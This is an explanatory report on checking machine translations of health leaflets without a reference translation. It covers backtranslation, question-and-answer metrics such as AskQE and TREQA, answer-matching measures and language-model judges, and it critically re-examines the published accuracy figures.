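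The cause is probably that the model memorized text from the training manuals. Manufacturers reuse text from one manual to the next, and 69 per cent of the passages in one test manual and 42 per cent in the other also appeared word for word in the training manuals. After training, 21 per cent of the model's backtranslations of unaltered passages were exact copies of the English original, up from 1 per cent, despite an instruction in the prompt not to correct, complete or improve the content. The model's score on the COMET quality metric rose from 80.0 to 84.9. A hospital that trained a translator on its own leaflets and chose the version with the best score could easily choose one that hides errors in those leaflets.

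Using a different program for the backtranslation should help with some errors. A program that has learned to pair an English term with the wrong Spanish one may reverse its own mistake when translating back, and a second program trained on other texts is less likely to do so. But some errors still disappeared in AskQE's test, which used GPT-4o to insert errors into human translations and Google Translate to backtranslate them.

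Some errors would go undetected whichever program translated the output back into English, because the English word is ambiguous. If a leaflet uses "drugs" to mean medicines and the translation says *drogas*, many Spanish readers will think of narcotics. But "drugs" is a good translation of *drogas*, so the back-translation would match the original and hide the error. A model that read the Spanish directly and answered in English might well give the same word.

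If the same language model translates in both directions, it should at least not see the original when translating back, because it can copy it. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark that translates English sentences into 29 languages and back, makes the return translation in a separate request with no context.

All of these tests used planted errors or deliberately difficult sentences. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) instead studied errors that language models made when translating Pali, an ancient Indian language, into English. A program translated 3,000 English passages back into Pali and compared the wording with the original. The 20 per cent of passages that this comparison marked as riskiest contained 67.1 per cent of the major errors. Backtranslation can evidently help find real errors, but a simpler score without backtranslation caught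 slightly more, 147 against 139.

Newer models may repair less than older ones. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, sent English texts through chains of four other languages and back. They report that when models are told to translate faithfully, they reproduce awkward phrasing instead of smoothing it over. Their main evidence is that models ranked in much the same order on idioms, ambiguous words and other traditional traps as on the rest of the texts. That is a good reason to use round trips to rank models, but a weaker one to trust the translation of a single message. Skorobogat and colleagues note that a correct round trip doesn't prove that the translations in between were correct, since the wrong level of formality, for example, can vanish on the way back.

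Their results also suggest that backtranslation is likely to add more errors with less widely used languages. The best model they tested, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, returned 97 per cent of texts in acceptable condition after chains of translations through widely used languages such as Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian. For two chains that included languages such as Amharic and Quechua, the figure was 59 per cent, and for the next best model it was 32 per cent. Each text went through five translations, so a single round trip would do less damage. Even so, when a message is translated into Amharic, more of the differences are likely to come from the backtranslation. Reading the Amharic directly may not help much, because a model that translates a language badly probably reads it badly too.

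## Comparing the answers and computing a score

A sender who sees "ten days" beside "two days" can tell that the answers differ, but a program needs a formula to compare them and a second formula to combine the results for several questions into one score.

### Exact match and token F1

The strictest comparison is exact match. The program first tidies both answers by putting them in lower case and deleting punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". For a source answer $a$ and an output answer $b$,

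$$\text{EM}(a,b) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \text{ and } b \text{ are identical after tidying} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Suppose the source answer has $s$ words, the output answer has $o$ words, and they have $c$ words in common. Precision is $P = c/o$, the proportion of the output answer that also occurs in the source answer. Recall is $R = c/s$, the proportion of the source answer that also occurs in the output answer. Token F1 combines the two:

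$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2c}{s+o}.$$

"Ten days" and "two days" have one word in common, so they score $2 \times 1 / (2+2) = 0.5$.

Exact match and token F1 both come from *SQuAD* (2016), which used them to grade programs on its questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. People scored only 77.0 per cent on exact match and 86.8 per cent on token F1, mostly because they included or left out inessential words, as in "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". SQuAD also compares each answer with several accepted ones and keeps the best score. AskQE has only one source answer per question, so a correct answer worded differently has fewer chances to match.

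Deleting punctuation before comparing answers is risky for medical texts. It lets "7,162" match "7162", but it also turns "2.5 mg" into "25 mg", so a tenfold overdose would get a perfect score on both exact match and token F1. Token F1 also ignores word order, so "two tablets every six hours" scores 1 against "six tablets every two hours".

### Three translations scored by hand

AskQE's score for a translation is the mean similarity over its $N$ questions,

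$$\text{AskQE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(a_i, b_i),$$

where $D$ can be token F1 or any other measure of similarity between two answers. The table applies token F1 to three of the English-to-Spanish examples that Ki and colleagues print: the swapped patient counts, the genome size without its lower limit, and a sentence in which GPT-4o had only changed "wash your hands" to "clean your hands".

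| Change to the translation | Source answer | Output answer | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped counts | 7,162 | 7162 | 1 |
| | 2,692 | 4470 | 0 |
| | 37.6% | 62.4% | 0 |
| | 4,470 | 2692 | 0 |
| | 62.4% | 37.6% | 0 |
| Missing lower limit | 26.4 to 31.7 kilobases | 31.7 kilobases | 0.67 |
| | 26.4 kilobases | 31.7 kilobases | 0.50 |
| | 31.7 kilobases | 31.7 kilobases | 1 |
| Harmless rewording | Wash your hands | Clean your hands | 0.67 |
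| | Throw it away | Discard it | 0.40 |

The means are 0.20 for the swapped counts, 0.72 for the missing limit and 0.53 for the rewording. The swap correctly gets a low score, but the harmless rewording scores well below the missing limit, an omission that Ki and colleagues class as critical. Exact match is worse, with means of 0.20, 0.33 and 0 in the same order, so the rewording scores lowest.

One problem is that word overlap gives paraphrases low scores. "Throw it away" and "Discard it" mean the same thing but share only the word "it". Word overlap also gives "26.4 kilobases" and "31.7 kilobases" half marks for sharing a unit, even though the question is about the number. Most doses and durations include a unit, so wrong ones will often get half marks too.

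Averaging across the questions then raises the genome sentence's score from 0.58 to 0.72, because the question about the upper limit still gets the right answer.

An answer can score well even when it reports missing information. For the Chinese translation that left out the bovine virus, Llama answered that the text mentioned no relationship between that virus and the mouse virus. A sender needs this warning, but the answer repeats most of the words of the source answer, so its token F1 is 0.57, higher than the mean for the harmless rewording.

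On average, the ranking is more sensible. In the test of the entailment check, translations with a synonym had a mean token F1 of 0.816, compared with 0.746 for omissions and 0.475 for altered meanings. But additions that changed the meaning averaged 0.809, almost the same as synonyms, so many individual additions must score higher than many synonyms.

Token F1 also depends on the length of the answer. In an example from *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026), the correct answer is "Sweden". The answer "Sweden" scores 1.00, and "The country is Sweden" scores 0.40. On a set of questions about long conversations, changing only the instructions for answering raised GPT-4o-mini's average token F1 from 18.7 to 52.9 per cent. AskQE partly avoids this problem by using the same instructions for both texts. The problem would be more serious for TREQA without a reference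 translation, where the source answers are much wordier than the output answers.

### Measures that look beyond shared words

Ki and colleagues also tried chrF, BLEU and SentenceBERT. ChrF counts the short runs of characters that two answers share, so "infected" gets some credit for matching "infection". BLEU usually counts runs of up to four words, which makes it poorly suited to answers of two or three words. Neither chrF nor BLEU works well for a paraphrase that uses entirely different words.

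SentenceBERT turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction. Answers with similar meanings should score high even if they share no words, but answers about the same subject can also score high when they contradict each other. SentenceBERT's average score was still 0.762 on Spanish translations with altered meanings, compared with 0.904 on translations with a synonym.

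A fourth option is to train a model on people's judgments of answers. Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2020) did this in *MOCHA*. Their model, LERC, takes the passage, the question and both answers, and outputs a score from 1 to 5. They started with BERT, an early Google language model, and trained it on about 40,000 answers that crowd workers had rated on the same scale.

The passage and the question help LERC recognise when a long answer contains the right short one. In one example, the question is what feature two doors have, and the correct answer is "soundproofed". LERC gave 4.98 to a full sentence saying the doors were heavily soundproofed so that the accused could not hear what was behind them. A version of BLEU that counts single words gave the same sentence 0.07 out of 1.

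Across six sets of questions, LERC's scores had an average correlation of 0.751 with the human ratings, against 0.486 for that version of BLEU. Chen and colleagues also wrote 200 pairs of answers that differed in one respect, such as "Quinn will be mad at Skylar" and "Quinn will not be mad at Skylar". LERC gave the better answer the higher score in 80 per cent of pairs, at least 14 percentage points above the other measures.

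LERC may also be weak on numbers. One of the six sets tests numerical reasoning, and Chen and colleagues removed from it every pair in which both answers were numbers, because two unequal numbers never match. This saved the raters some work but removed examples of an error that is serious in a medicine leaflet. A program could handle many questions about quantities by first comparing the figures with a simple rule, then using a model only for the wording around them.

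Deutsch and Roth (2022), in *Benchmarking Answer Verification Methods for Question Answering-Based Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, compared several measures of whether two answers match, using 600 pairs of answers from checks on summaries. They labelled each pair by hand as having the same meaning or not, then, for each measure, chose the cut-off that gave the best accuracy. One measure was BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their embeddings.

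| Measure | Generated and human summaries, first set | Generated and human summaries, second set | Generated summaries and articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 64.5% | 78.5% | 76.0% |
| Token F1 | 84.0% | 79.5% | 91.0% |
| BERTScore | 81.0% | 79.5% | 82.5% |
| LERC | 85.0% | 88.0% | 88.5% |

Token F1 did best in the last column, probably because the summarising programs had copied much of their wording from the articles. LERC had a clear advantage in the second set, where people had written one of the two summaries in their own words. It gave the pair "emergency responders" and "paramedics" 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, while token F1 gave it 0. A backtranslation keeps many of the source's words but rephrases others, so AskQE's answers probably fall between these two cases.

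More accurate comparisons did not always improve the whole check. On the second set, Deutsch and Roth found that a version that accepted any answer agreed with human ratings of the summaries about as well as the best versions. Those summaries contained few factual errors, so comparing answers could catch little. Accepting any answer would be useless to a sender, because the check would accept "two days" even when the source text has "ten days".

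Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, found a larger effect when the task was to decide whether a summary contained a factual error. They changed only the method of comparing answers. Accuracy, giving equal weight to sound and faulty summaries, was 68.4 per cent with exact match, 71.7 with token F1, 71.8 with the original LERC and 77.5 with a LERC built on a stronger language model. Both versions of LERC used the same human ratings, so the improvement between them came from the stronger model.

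Fabbri and colleagues also gave a score of 0 to any question that a model classified as unanswerable from the article. Without this rule, accuracy fell to 72.1 per cent. A similar rule in AskQE would give the answer about the missing bovine virus a score of 0 instead of 0.57.

### Language models as judges

A general language model can also judge whether two answers mean the same thing. It should be able to match "Throw it away" with "Discard it", and "Poland" with "The early Polish state". The second pair, from *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), scores 0 on token F1.

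Fernandes and colleagues tried this for TREQA but found that the models gave many answers the same score of 4, so they used LERC instead. Ties are a problem for TREQA because it has to rank competing translations. They matter less to a sender, who mainly needs to know whether each pair of answers matches.

Recent results for that simpler task are mostly good. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gave models a question, a correct answer and a new answer to compare with it. Even small recent models agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another. In *ListQA* (2026), the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with people on 92.8 per cent of 3,313 items from lists of facts, and was slightly stricter overall.

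Some judges are less reliable. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy. GPT-5.4 graded its answers from 0 to 2, giving an average of 1.442 for correctness, while people gave 1.240. Their agreement, measured by kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.144, compared with 0.793 for ListQA.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this gap. A student's question about policy can need a long answer that is partly right, while an item in a list is usually a name or short phrase. GPT-5.4 also graded the answers against passages from policy documents. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges tend to give wrong answers too much credit when they have no correct answer for comparison. When they do have one, their grading reflects its omissions.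 AskQE always has a source answer and most of its answers are short, so it should suit a language model judge fairly well. But if the source answer leaves out a condition, the judge may accept an output answer that leaves it out too.

The order of the answers in the prompt can affect the judgment. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore uses two judgments, with the answers in a different order in each. Each judgment is scored 0 for no match, 2 for a partial match or 4 for a full match, and the final score is the average of the two divided by 4.

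Smaller models can do this work and need less compute. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* found that the accuracy of Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters differed by only 1.4 per cent on average. When they disagreed, the smaller one was usually stricter and rejected rewordings that were less obvious. This is the better kind of mistake for a health message, because a false alarm takes the sender only a moment to read, while a missed error could do the neighbour much more harm.

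Lee, Lee and colleagues, in *Return of EM*, accept that language models are the most reliable judges but object that they are costly and that their decisions are hard to interpret. Instead, they expand the list of accepted answers to include other ways of writing the same name, date or number, then check whether the given answer matches any of them. A clinic could check such a list once and use it for every translation of a leaflet. The approach is less promising for instructions such as "wash your hands", which people can phrase in too many ways to list.

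### One wrong answer among many

A perfect judge would fix the scores for individual answers, but the mean could still hide a serious error. If one answer out of $N$ is completely wrong and the rest are right, the score is

$$1 - \frac{1}{N}.$$

If one answer scores 0 and the rest score 1, the average is 0.67 with three questions and 0.90 with ten. In AskQE's test, translations with no error worse than a misspelling averaged 0.840 by token F1. A translated leaflet checked with ten questions could therefore give the wrong number of days and still score higher than a sentence with a typo.

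The mean makes more sense as an estimate of how much of the text's meaning the translation preserves. Fernandes and colleagues define TREQA's score as the average similarity over all the questions a model might generate, and estimate it from the questions the model does generate. An average is a reasonable way to rank translations of a novel, but it is less suitable for a health message, where correct details elsewhere don't make up for a wrong dose.

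Using the lowest score instead of the mean would make a wrong dose count fully, however many other answers were right. With token F1, though, the lowest scores in the three worked examples are 0 for the swapped counts, 0.50 for the missing limit and 0.40 for the rewording. The rewording is harmless but still ranks below the missing limit.

Using the lowest score also makes false alarms more common as the number of questions grows. Suppose each question has a 5 per cent chance of producing a mismatch by accident, independently of the others. The chance of a false alarm is then 14 per cent with three questions and 40 per cent with ten.

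Another alternative is to give important questions more weight. With a weight $w_i$ for each question, the score becomes

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,D(a_i,b_i)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

If four questions are asked about a leaflet and only the answer about the number of days is wrong, equal weights give a score of 0.75. Giving that question three times the weight of each of the others lowers the score to 0.50.

It is hard to decide which questions are important. In *QuestEval*, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021) trained a model to do this for summaries of news articles. They counted a question as important if the human summary of the article answered it. They applied the resulting weights to the part of the score that measured how much of the article's content the summary covered. Compared with equal weights, these weights raised the correlation with human ratings of relevance from 0.375 to 0.392 but lowered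 the correlation with ratings of factual consistency from 0.437 to 0.420. The average correlation across four qualities hardly changed.

Translators normally keep the less important parts of a text, so their translations provide no similar record of what matters. Scialom and colleagues also point out that the buyer and the seller may want different information from the same contract. For a leaflet, a pharmacist could assign the weights by hand, or a language model could estimate how much harm a wrong answer would do.

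### From a score to a verdict

A sender needs a rule for turning a score, such as 0.72, into a decision about whether to send the message. The simplest rule is to reject every translation that scores below a fixed threshold. Fabbri and colleagues chose their threshold using summaries that people had already labelled as correct or incorrect. A threshold chosen this way works only if a given score means much the same for new texts as for the labelled ones.

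The same AskQE score can mean different things in different languages. When Gemma-2 27B wrote and answered the questions using atomic facts, Chinese translations with a misspelling had an average token F1 of 0.632, while Tagalog translations with an altered meaning averaged 0.678. A single threshold for both languages would therefore tend to reject the harmless Chinese errors before the serious Tagalog ones. Separate thresholds would help, but no threshold can sort the worked examples correctly. Any threshold that accepts the rewording at 0.53 also accepts the omission at 0.72.

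Ki and colleagues also tried counting mismatched answers and rejecting a translation if the count exceeded a limit of one, three or five. If two answers that don't match exactly count as a mismatch, the translation with the swapped counts has four mismatches, and the ones with the omission and the rewording have two each. A limit of one rejects all three translations, a limit of three rejects only the one with the swap, and a limit of five accepts all three. AskQE asks an average of about 3.4 questions per sentence, so few translations could exceed five mismatches.

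Counting mismatched answers prevents correct answers from offsetting a wrong one, as they can in an average. But a count gives a mismatch about a dose the same weight as one about a synonym, and longer texts have more chances to exceed the limit on mismatches.

Their third method, a two-component Gaussian mixture, needs no labelled examples. It treats the scores of a large batch of translations as a blend of two bell curves, one for a low-scoring group and one for a high-scoring group. The density of a score $x$ is

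$$p(x) = \pi\,\mathcal{N}(x;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2) + (1-\pi)\,\mathcal{N}(x;\mu_2,\sigma_2^2),$$

where $\pi$ is the share of translations in the low group, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the centres of the two curves, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are their widths. The program finds the values that best fit the batch. It then calculates the probability that each translation belongs to the low group,

$$P(\text{low}\mid x) = \frac{\pi\,\mathcal{N}(x;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}{p(x)},$$

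and rejects those that probably do. Suppose the groups are equally large and equally spread out, with centres at 0.5 and 0.9. The boundary is then halfway between them, at 0.7, so the genome sentence passes and the harmless rewording fails.

Ki and colleagues used this method to turn the scores of AskQE and competing methods into decisions they could compare with those of experts. It assumes that the two groups correspond to good and bad translations, but the calculation doesn't guarantee this. The program still fits two groups when every translation in the batch is good or every one is bad, so it may reject the less good translations in a good batch or accept the best ones in a bad batch. Bell curves also fit token F1 scores poorly, because short answers produce only a few possible scores, with many at exactly 0 or 1.

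How a message is judged also depends on the other messages in the batch. This is acceptable for a researcher comparing metrics on thousands of sentences, but a sender with only one message has no batch and would have to use a cutoff based on other people's texts.

### Leaving out the score

The program can also skip the calculation and show the sender the answers. Ki and colleagues suggest listing either all the questions with both answers or only those where the answers differ, and they showed the full list to participants in their user study. A sender who reads "26.4 kilobases" beside "31.7 kilobases" will probably notice that the numbers differ even though the unit matches, and can see that "Discard it" is fine. The sender may also know which details matter most to the neighbour, and a general set of weights can't capture that.

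The sender can quickly read the full list of answer pairs for a sentence with three questions. A long leaflet could produce dozens of pairs, most of them identical, so a list of only the differences would be more practical. But a program then has to decide which answers differ, and if it wrongly treats two as the same, the sender never sees the error. Exact match works better as a filter here than as a score because it shows the sender every change of wording and lets them judge whether it matters, provided the tidying doesn't delete decimal points.

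## How well the scores agree with expert judgments of translations

A score is useful to a sender only if it is low for the translations that experts consider bad. Ki and colleagues tested AskQE first on errors that GPT-4o had inserted into good translations, then on errors that professionals had found in the output of real translation programs. AskQE did well in the first test and much less well in the second.

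### Planted errors

The planted errors make up a dataset called ContraTICO. It is based on TICO-19, a collection of English texts about COVID-19 with human translations into many languages. The texts include medical conversations, scientific articles, encyclopedia entries and travel advice. Ki and colleagues took 971 sentences and their translations into Spanish, French, Hindi, Tagalog and Chinese, languages American hospitals often need. GPT-4o rewrote each translation eight times, adding a different kind of error each time, producing 38,840 faulty translations.

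| Kind of error | Severity | What GPT-4o had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | Minor | Misspell one or two important words |
| Word order | Minor | Rearrange the sentence but keep its meaning |
| Synonym | Minor | Replace one or two words with synonyms |
| Intensifier | Minor | Make a word stronger or weaker, as in "high fever" for "fever" |
| Harmless expansion | Minor | Add a word or two that the context already implied |
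| Harmful expansion | Critical | Add words that change the meaning |
| Omission | Critical | Remove one or two words so that the meaning changes |
| Alteration | Critical | Add or remove a "not", or replace a word with its opposite |

The severity of each error comes from the instruction GPT-4o received, and some of the worked examples in those instructions are doubtful. One expansion presented as harmless changes "the patient" to "the adult patient" in a rule about who should stay away from the surgery. A parent with a sick child could easily conclude that the rule doesn't apply. An example of an omission turns "fever, dry cough and fatigue" into "fatigue and fatigue", which readers would recognise as a mistake.

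Ki and colleagues compared AskQE's scores on these translations with those of three other quality estimation systems. Two, xCOMET and MetricX, are neural networks trained on human ratings of translations. Their scales run in opposite directions, so a good translation gets a high xCOMET score and a low MetricX score. The third, BT-Score, compares the source text with a backtranslation using BERTScore, so it resembles AskQE without the questions.

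The comparison used Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise together in a straight line and −1 when one falls in a straight line as the other rises. AskQE with token F1 had an average correlation across the five languages of 0.871 with xCOMET, −0.923 with MetricX and 0.877 with BT-Score. Correlations between two metrics on single sentences are rarely that strong.

The likely explanation is that each correlation is calculated from only eight points, one average for each kind of error. Ki and colleagues don't say so, but their printed averages support this. For Spanish, the eight averages for AskQE with SentenceBERT correlate at 0.982 with those for xCOMET, −0.963 with those for MetricX and 0.955 with those for BT-Score. They report 0.983, −0.964 and 0.955, which are the same apart from rounding.

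The high correlations therefore show that AskQE and the other systems rank eight kinds of error similarly when their scores are averaged over hundreds of sentences. They are very weak evidence of agreement on any one sentence. Much of the agreement also comes from alterations, the kind of error that every system rates as far worse than the rest. Without alterations, the Spanish correlation weakens to 0.78 with xCOMET and −0.71 with MetricX.

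The evaluation is also somewhat circular. Ki and colleagues used xCOMET to confirm that their critical errors were worse than their minor ones, and they chose Llama-3 70B with atomic facts partly because its scores correlated best with those of xCOMET and the other two systems. Testing whether the scores agree with experts requires expert judgments.

### Errors that professionals marked

Ki and colleagues used BioMQM for that test, a dataset introduced in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (Zouhar, Ding and colleagues, 2024). It contains abstracts of medical papers, translated by the programs that 21 teams had entered in the biomedical part of WMT21. Forty-six linguists with experience of medical texts marked at most five errors in each segment. The dataset has about 25,000 annotated segments in 11 language directions, and Ki and colleagues used those translated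 from English into German, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese.

The mix of natural errors differs from that of planted ones. The linguists' marks include 1,575 spelling mistakes, 1,447 passages that didn't read fluently, 1,297 mistranslations and 771 wrong terms, but only 44 additions. They include no omissions, although omission is one of ContraTICO's three critical errors. The linguists had to mark omissions in the source text, and Ki and colleagues kept only segments with no errors marked in the source, so this filter may have removed the omissions.

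They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which looks at pairs of translations. A pair is concordant if the metric and the experts prefer the same translation and discordant if they prefer different ones. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs, and leaving ties aside,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

A metric that always agrees with the experts gets a $\tau$ of 1, and one that guesses gets about 0. AskQE with SentenceBERT reached 0.265, the highest of the methods compared. This means it put about 63 per cent of pairs, or $(1+\tau)/2$, in the right order. The exact share depends on how ties were handled, and there must have been many, since the experts give all segments without errors the same score.

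A result of 0.265 is modest, but respectable for a method that needs neither a reference translation nor training on human ratings. A 1 was not achievable, because annotators differ in how strictly they score. Zouhar and colleagues found these differences so large that they had to rescale each person's scores before training a metric on them. Their version of COMET, which also uses a reference translation, reached 0.287 on a partly different set of language pairs.

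But AskQE's lead over xCOMET and MetricX may be specific to medicine. Zouhar and colleagues built BioMQM to show that metrics trained on human ratings, mostly of news and similar texts, lose much of their advantage on medical texts. Training on medical judgments recovered some of that advantage. COMET's tau rose from 0.287 to 0.313 with 1,000 judgments and to 0.328 with 6,000. A hospital group that employs translators might gain more by having them rate a thousand of its own sentences than by switching to a question-based score.

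The expert scores also don't single out the errors that matter most to a sender. The linguists could label an error critical, but a critical error carries the same penalty as a major one.

### What the gap means for one sentence

Ki and colleagues also sorted the segments by their worst error and averaged AskQE's scores for each group.

| Worst error in the segment | Token F1 | Exact match | SentenceBERT |
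|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.736 | 0.426 | 0.830 |
| Minor | 0.720 | 0.414 | 0.825 |
| Major | 0.700 | 0.406 | 0.823 |
| Critical | 0.688 | 0.382 | 0.819 |

The scores in every column are in the right order, and the researchers conclude that AskQE distinguishes between levels of severity. This holds for averages of large groups. The difference in token F1 between minor and critical errors is 0.032, less than a quarter of the 0.144 difference for the planted errors.

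Such differences are small compared with how much one answer can change a single sentence's score. AskQE asked about 3.4 questions per segment, so one completely wrong answer lowers the score by about 0.29. The difference between neutral and critical, 0.048, is a sixth of that. Writing "Discard it" instead of "Throw it away" in one answer would lower the score by 0.18, nearly four times as much as the average critical error.

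The chance of ranking two segments correctly depends on how widely the scores vary within each group, which Ki and colleagues don't report. Suppose the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.2, a plausible value for averages of three or four answers. The probability that a random critical segment scores below a random neutral one is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.736-0.688}{0.2\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.57,$$

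where $\Phi$ gives the area under the standard bell curve up to that point. A coin would get 0.50.

Pooling the languages understates the score gap between neutral segments and those with a major or critical error, because German has 1,520 of the 2,126 major errors and German translations score fairly high regardless of their errors. Within a single language, the gap ranges from 0.046 for Russian to 0.148 for French, but the French figure is unreliable because the linguists made only 14 neutral remarks about French. The other four languages average about 0.065, which is larger than the pooled 0.048 but still less than a quarter of one answer.

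As with the planted errors, baseline scores differ between languages. Spanish segments with a major or critical error average 0.728, higher than the 0.705 average for Chinese segments with only neutral remarks.

### The accuracy of 75.75 per cent

Ki and colleagues put the most emphasis on their results from a simulated decision to accept or reject each segment. The experts' verdict is to reject any segment with a major or critical error and accept the rest. Ki and colleagues also convert each method's scores into verdicts, mostly using the mixture of two bell curves. Decision accuracy is the percentage of segments on which a method's verdict matches the experts' verdict.

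| Method | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|
| AskQE, token F1 | 75.75% |
| AskQE, SentenceBERT | 63.77% |
| AskQE, limit of one mismatch | 42.16% |
| AskQE, limit of three mismatches | 68.37% |
| AskQE, limit of five mismatches | 74.19% |
| BT-Score | 68.85% |
| xCOMET, score | 63.77% |
| xCOMET, marked errors | 61.00% |
| MetricX | 59.57% |

The version of AskQE that uses SentenceBERT has the highest tau, but its decision accuracy is the same as xCOMET's. The version that uses token F1 has the highest decision accuracy.

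The results for the three mismatch rules give the first reason for doubt. Accuracy rises from 42 to 68 to 74 per cent as the rule becomes more lenient. Few segments have enough questions to exceed the limit of five mismatches, so the rule with that limit must accept nearly all of them, yet its accuracy is within two percentage points of the best result.

A stronger sign comes from the appendix, where Ki and colleagues count the errors the linguists marked and how many of them were in segments where AskQE, using token F1, disagreed with the experts' verdict.

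| Severity | Errors marked | Errors in segments with different verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 510 | 70 |
| Minor | 3,960 | 751 |
| Major | 2,126 | 2,102 |
| Critical | 141 | 138 |

The experts reject any segment with a major or critical error, so if AskQE's verdict on such a segment differs from theirs, AskQE accepted it. If the two counts cover the same segments, AskQE accepted the translations that contained 2,240 of the 2,267 serious errors. The 821 neutral and minor errors in the last column are consistent with this, since many were probably in segments that also had a serious error.

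A sender could get about the same accuracy by accepting every translation unread. Ki and colleagues give no figure for such a rule, but their tables put a limit on how far AskQE could have beaten it. AskQE gains on the rule only where it rightly rejects a bad segment, and it loses wherever it wrongly rejects a good one. Each rightly rejected segment contains at least one of the 27 serious errors on which the verdicts agreed, so there are at most 27 such segments. Out of 5,216 segments, that makes

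$$\frac{27}{5216} \approx 0.5 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Accepting every segment would therefore score at least 75.2 per cent, and it would score higher than AskQE if AskQE wrongly rejected more than 27 good segments. It would also score far higher than every other method in the table.

This is an inference from counts of errors, and one segment can contain several errors. Also, Ki and colleagues say they took their 5,216 segments from BioMQM's development set, but Zouhar and colleagues list only 2,992 segments with an English source there. Anyone with the released data could check the inference by counting the segments that have no major or critical error. In BioMQM as a whole, 72 per cent of segments have no errors of any kind, so a rule that accepts every translation would be right at least 72 per cent of the time.

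The result may not be stable either. In the GitHub project *AskQE-BinaryQA*, erythm reports a tau of 0.171 and a decision accuracy of about 50 per cent for the original method on BioMQM. The project's documentation doesn't name the model that answered the questions, so this is weak evidence. Replacing the open questions with yes/no questions raised the accuracy to 59.2 per cent and left tau about the same, at 0.162.

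The experts were answering a different question from the sender's, so AskQE could be right to accept translations in which they found major errors. Many of those errors are spelling mistakes, which a backtranslation often corrects and which may never mislead the neighbour. But this doesn't justify accepting translations with critical errors, and AskQE accepted the translations containing 138 of the 141 critical errors.

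When this method turned the average score for the questions and answers into a verdict, it caught hardly any of the translations that experts would have stopped. The questions and answers may still be useful to a person who reads them.

### Choosing between literary translations

TREQA has an easier task, because it only has to pick the better of two translations of the same paragraph. Fernandes and colleagues report how often it agreed with experts, and compare it with COMET, xCOMET and GEMBA-MQM. GEMBA-MQM prompts a language model to list a translation's errors and their severity, as an MQM annotator would, and calculates a score from the list.

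On the 180 pairs of literary paragraphs, TREQA's best result with a reference was 65.0 per cent, against 62.2 for COMET and 61.7 for xCOMET. MTEQA, the question-based metric from 2021, got 43.3 per cent, worse than guessing. Without a reference, TREQA's best result was 57.8 per cent, xCOMET got 55.6, and GEMBA-MQM got between 40.6 and 55.0 depending on the model.

These leads are small. With a reference, TREQA chose correctly in 117 pairs and COMET in 112. Without one, TREQA chose correctly in 104 and xCOMET in 100. On 180 pairs, chance can move a result by about seven percentage points in either direction. The TREQA figures are also the best of six combinations of model and question type, so someone who had to choose a combination in advance could not have relied on any lead. Without a reference, three of the six did worse than xCOMET.

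Fernandes and colleagues made a similar comparison on the German, French and Russian novels, where the choice was between a Google Translate version and a human translation. No method used a reference translation, and TREQA's figures here are for questions written with access to both translations.

| Method and model | German | French | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET | 53.3% | 41.3% | 54.7% |
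| GEMBA-MQM, GPT-4o | 44.0% | 33.3% | 52.0% |
| GEMBA-MQM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.0% | 54.0% | 61.3% |
| GEMBA-MQM, Qwen2.5-72B | 55.3% | 44.0% | 55.3% |
| TREQA, GPT-4o | 46.7% | 43.3% | 56.0% |
| TREQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.0% | 47.3% | 58.0% |
| TREQA, Qwen2.5-72B | 45.4% | 46.7% | 58.7% |

Whether asking questions works better than listing errors seems to depend on the model. GEMBA-MQM with Claude has the best result in all three languages, and on the German novels it is ten points ahead of any version of TREQA. With GPT-4o, however, asking questions worked better than listing errors in every language, and with Qwen it worked better in two of the three.

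For French, every method except GEMBA-MQM with Claude scored the wrong translation higher more often than the right one. This is probably because a professional translator of novels takes liberties with the wording, while Google Translate stays close to the original. Questions with short factual answers favor close translations, which is a weakness in judging a novel but matters much less for a medicine leaflet.

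### Models that look for errors directly

A sender could skip the questions and ask a language model whether the translation contains a serious error. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) tested this on English-to-German translations. The model received the source text and its translation and had to answer in one word.

They avoided the problem with decision accuracy by using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let $TP$ be the bad translations that a method rejects, $FN$ the bad ones that it accepts, $TN$ the good ones that it accepts and $FP$ the good ones that it rejects. Then

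$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

Perfect verdicts give a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1. A method that accepts every translation gets 0 by convention, however rare the bad translations are. One of the three test sets, from WMT22, has 16,329 good translations and 951 bad ones, so accepting them all would be 94.5 per cent accurate but still have an MCC of 0.

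| Model | SynCED-EnDe | WMT22 | WMT21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, short instruction only | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
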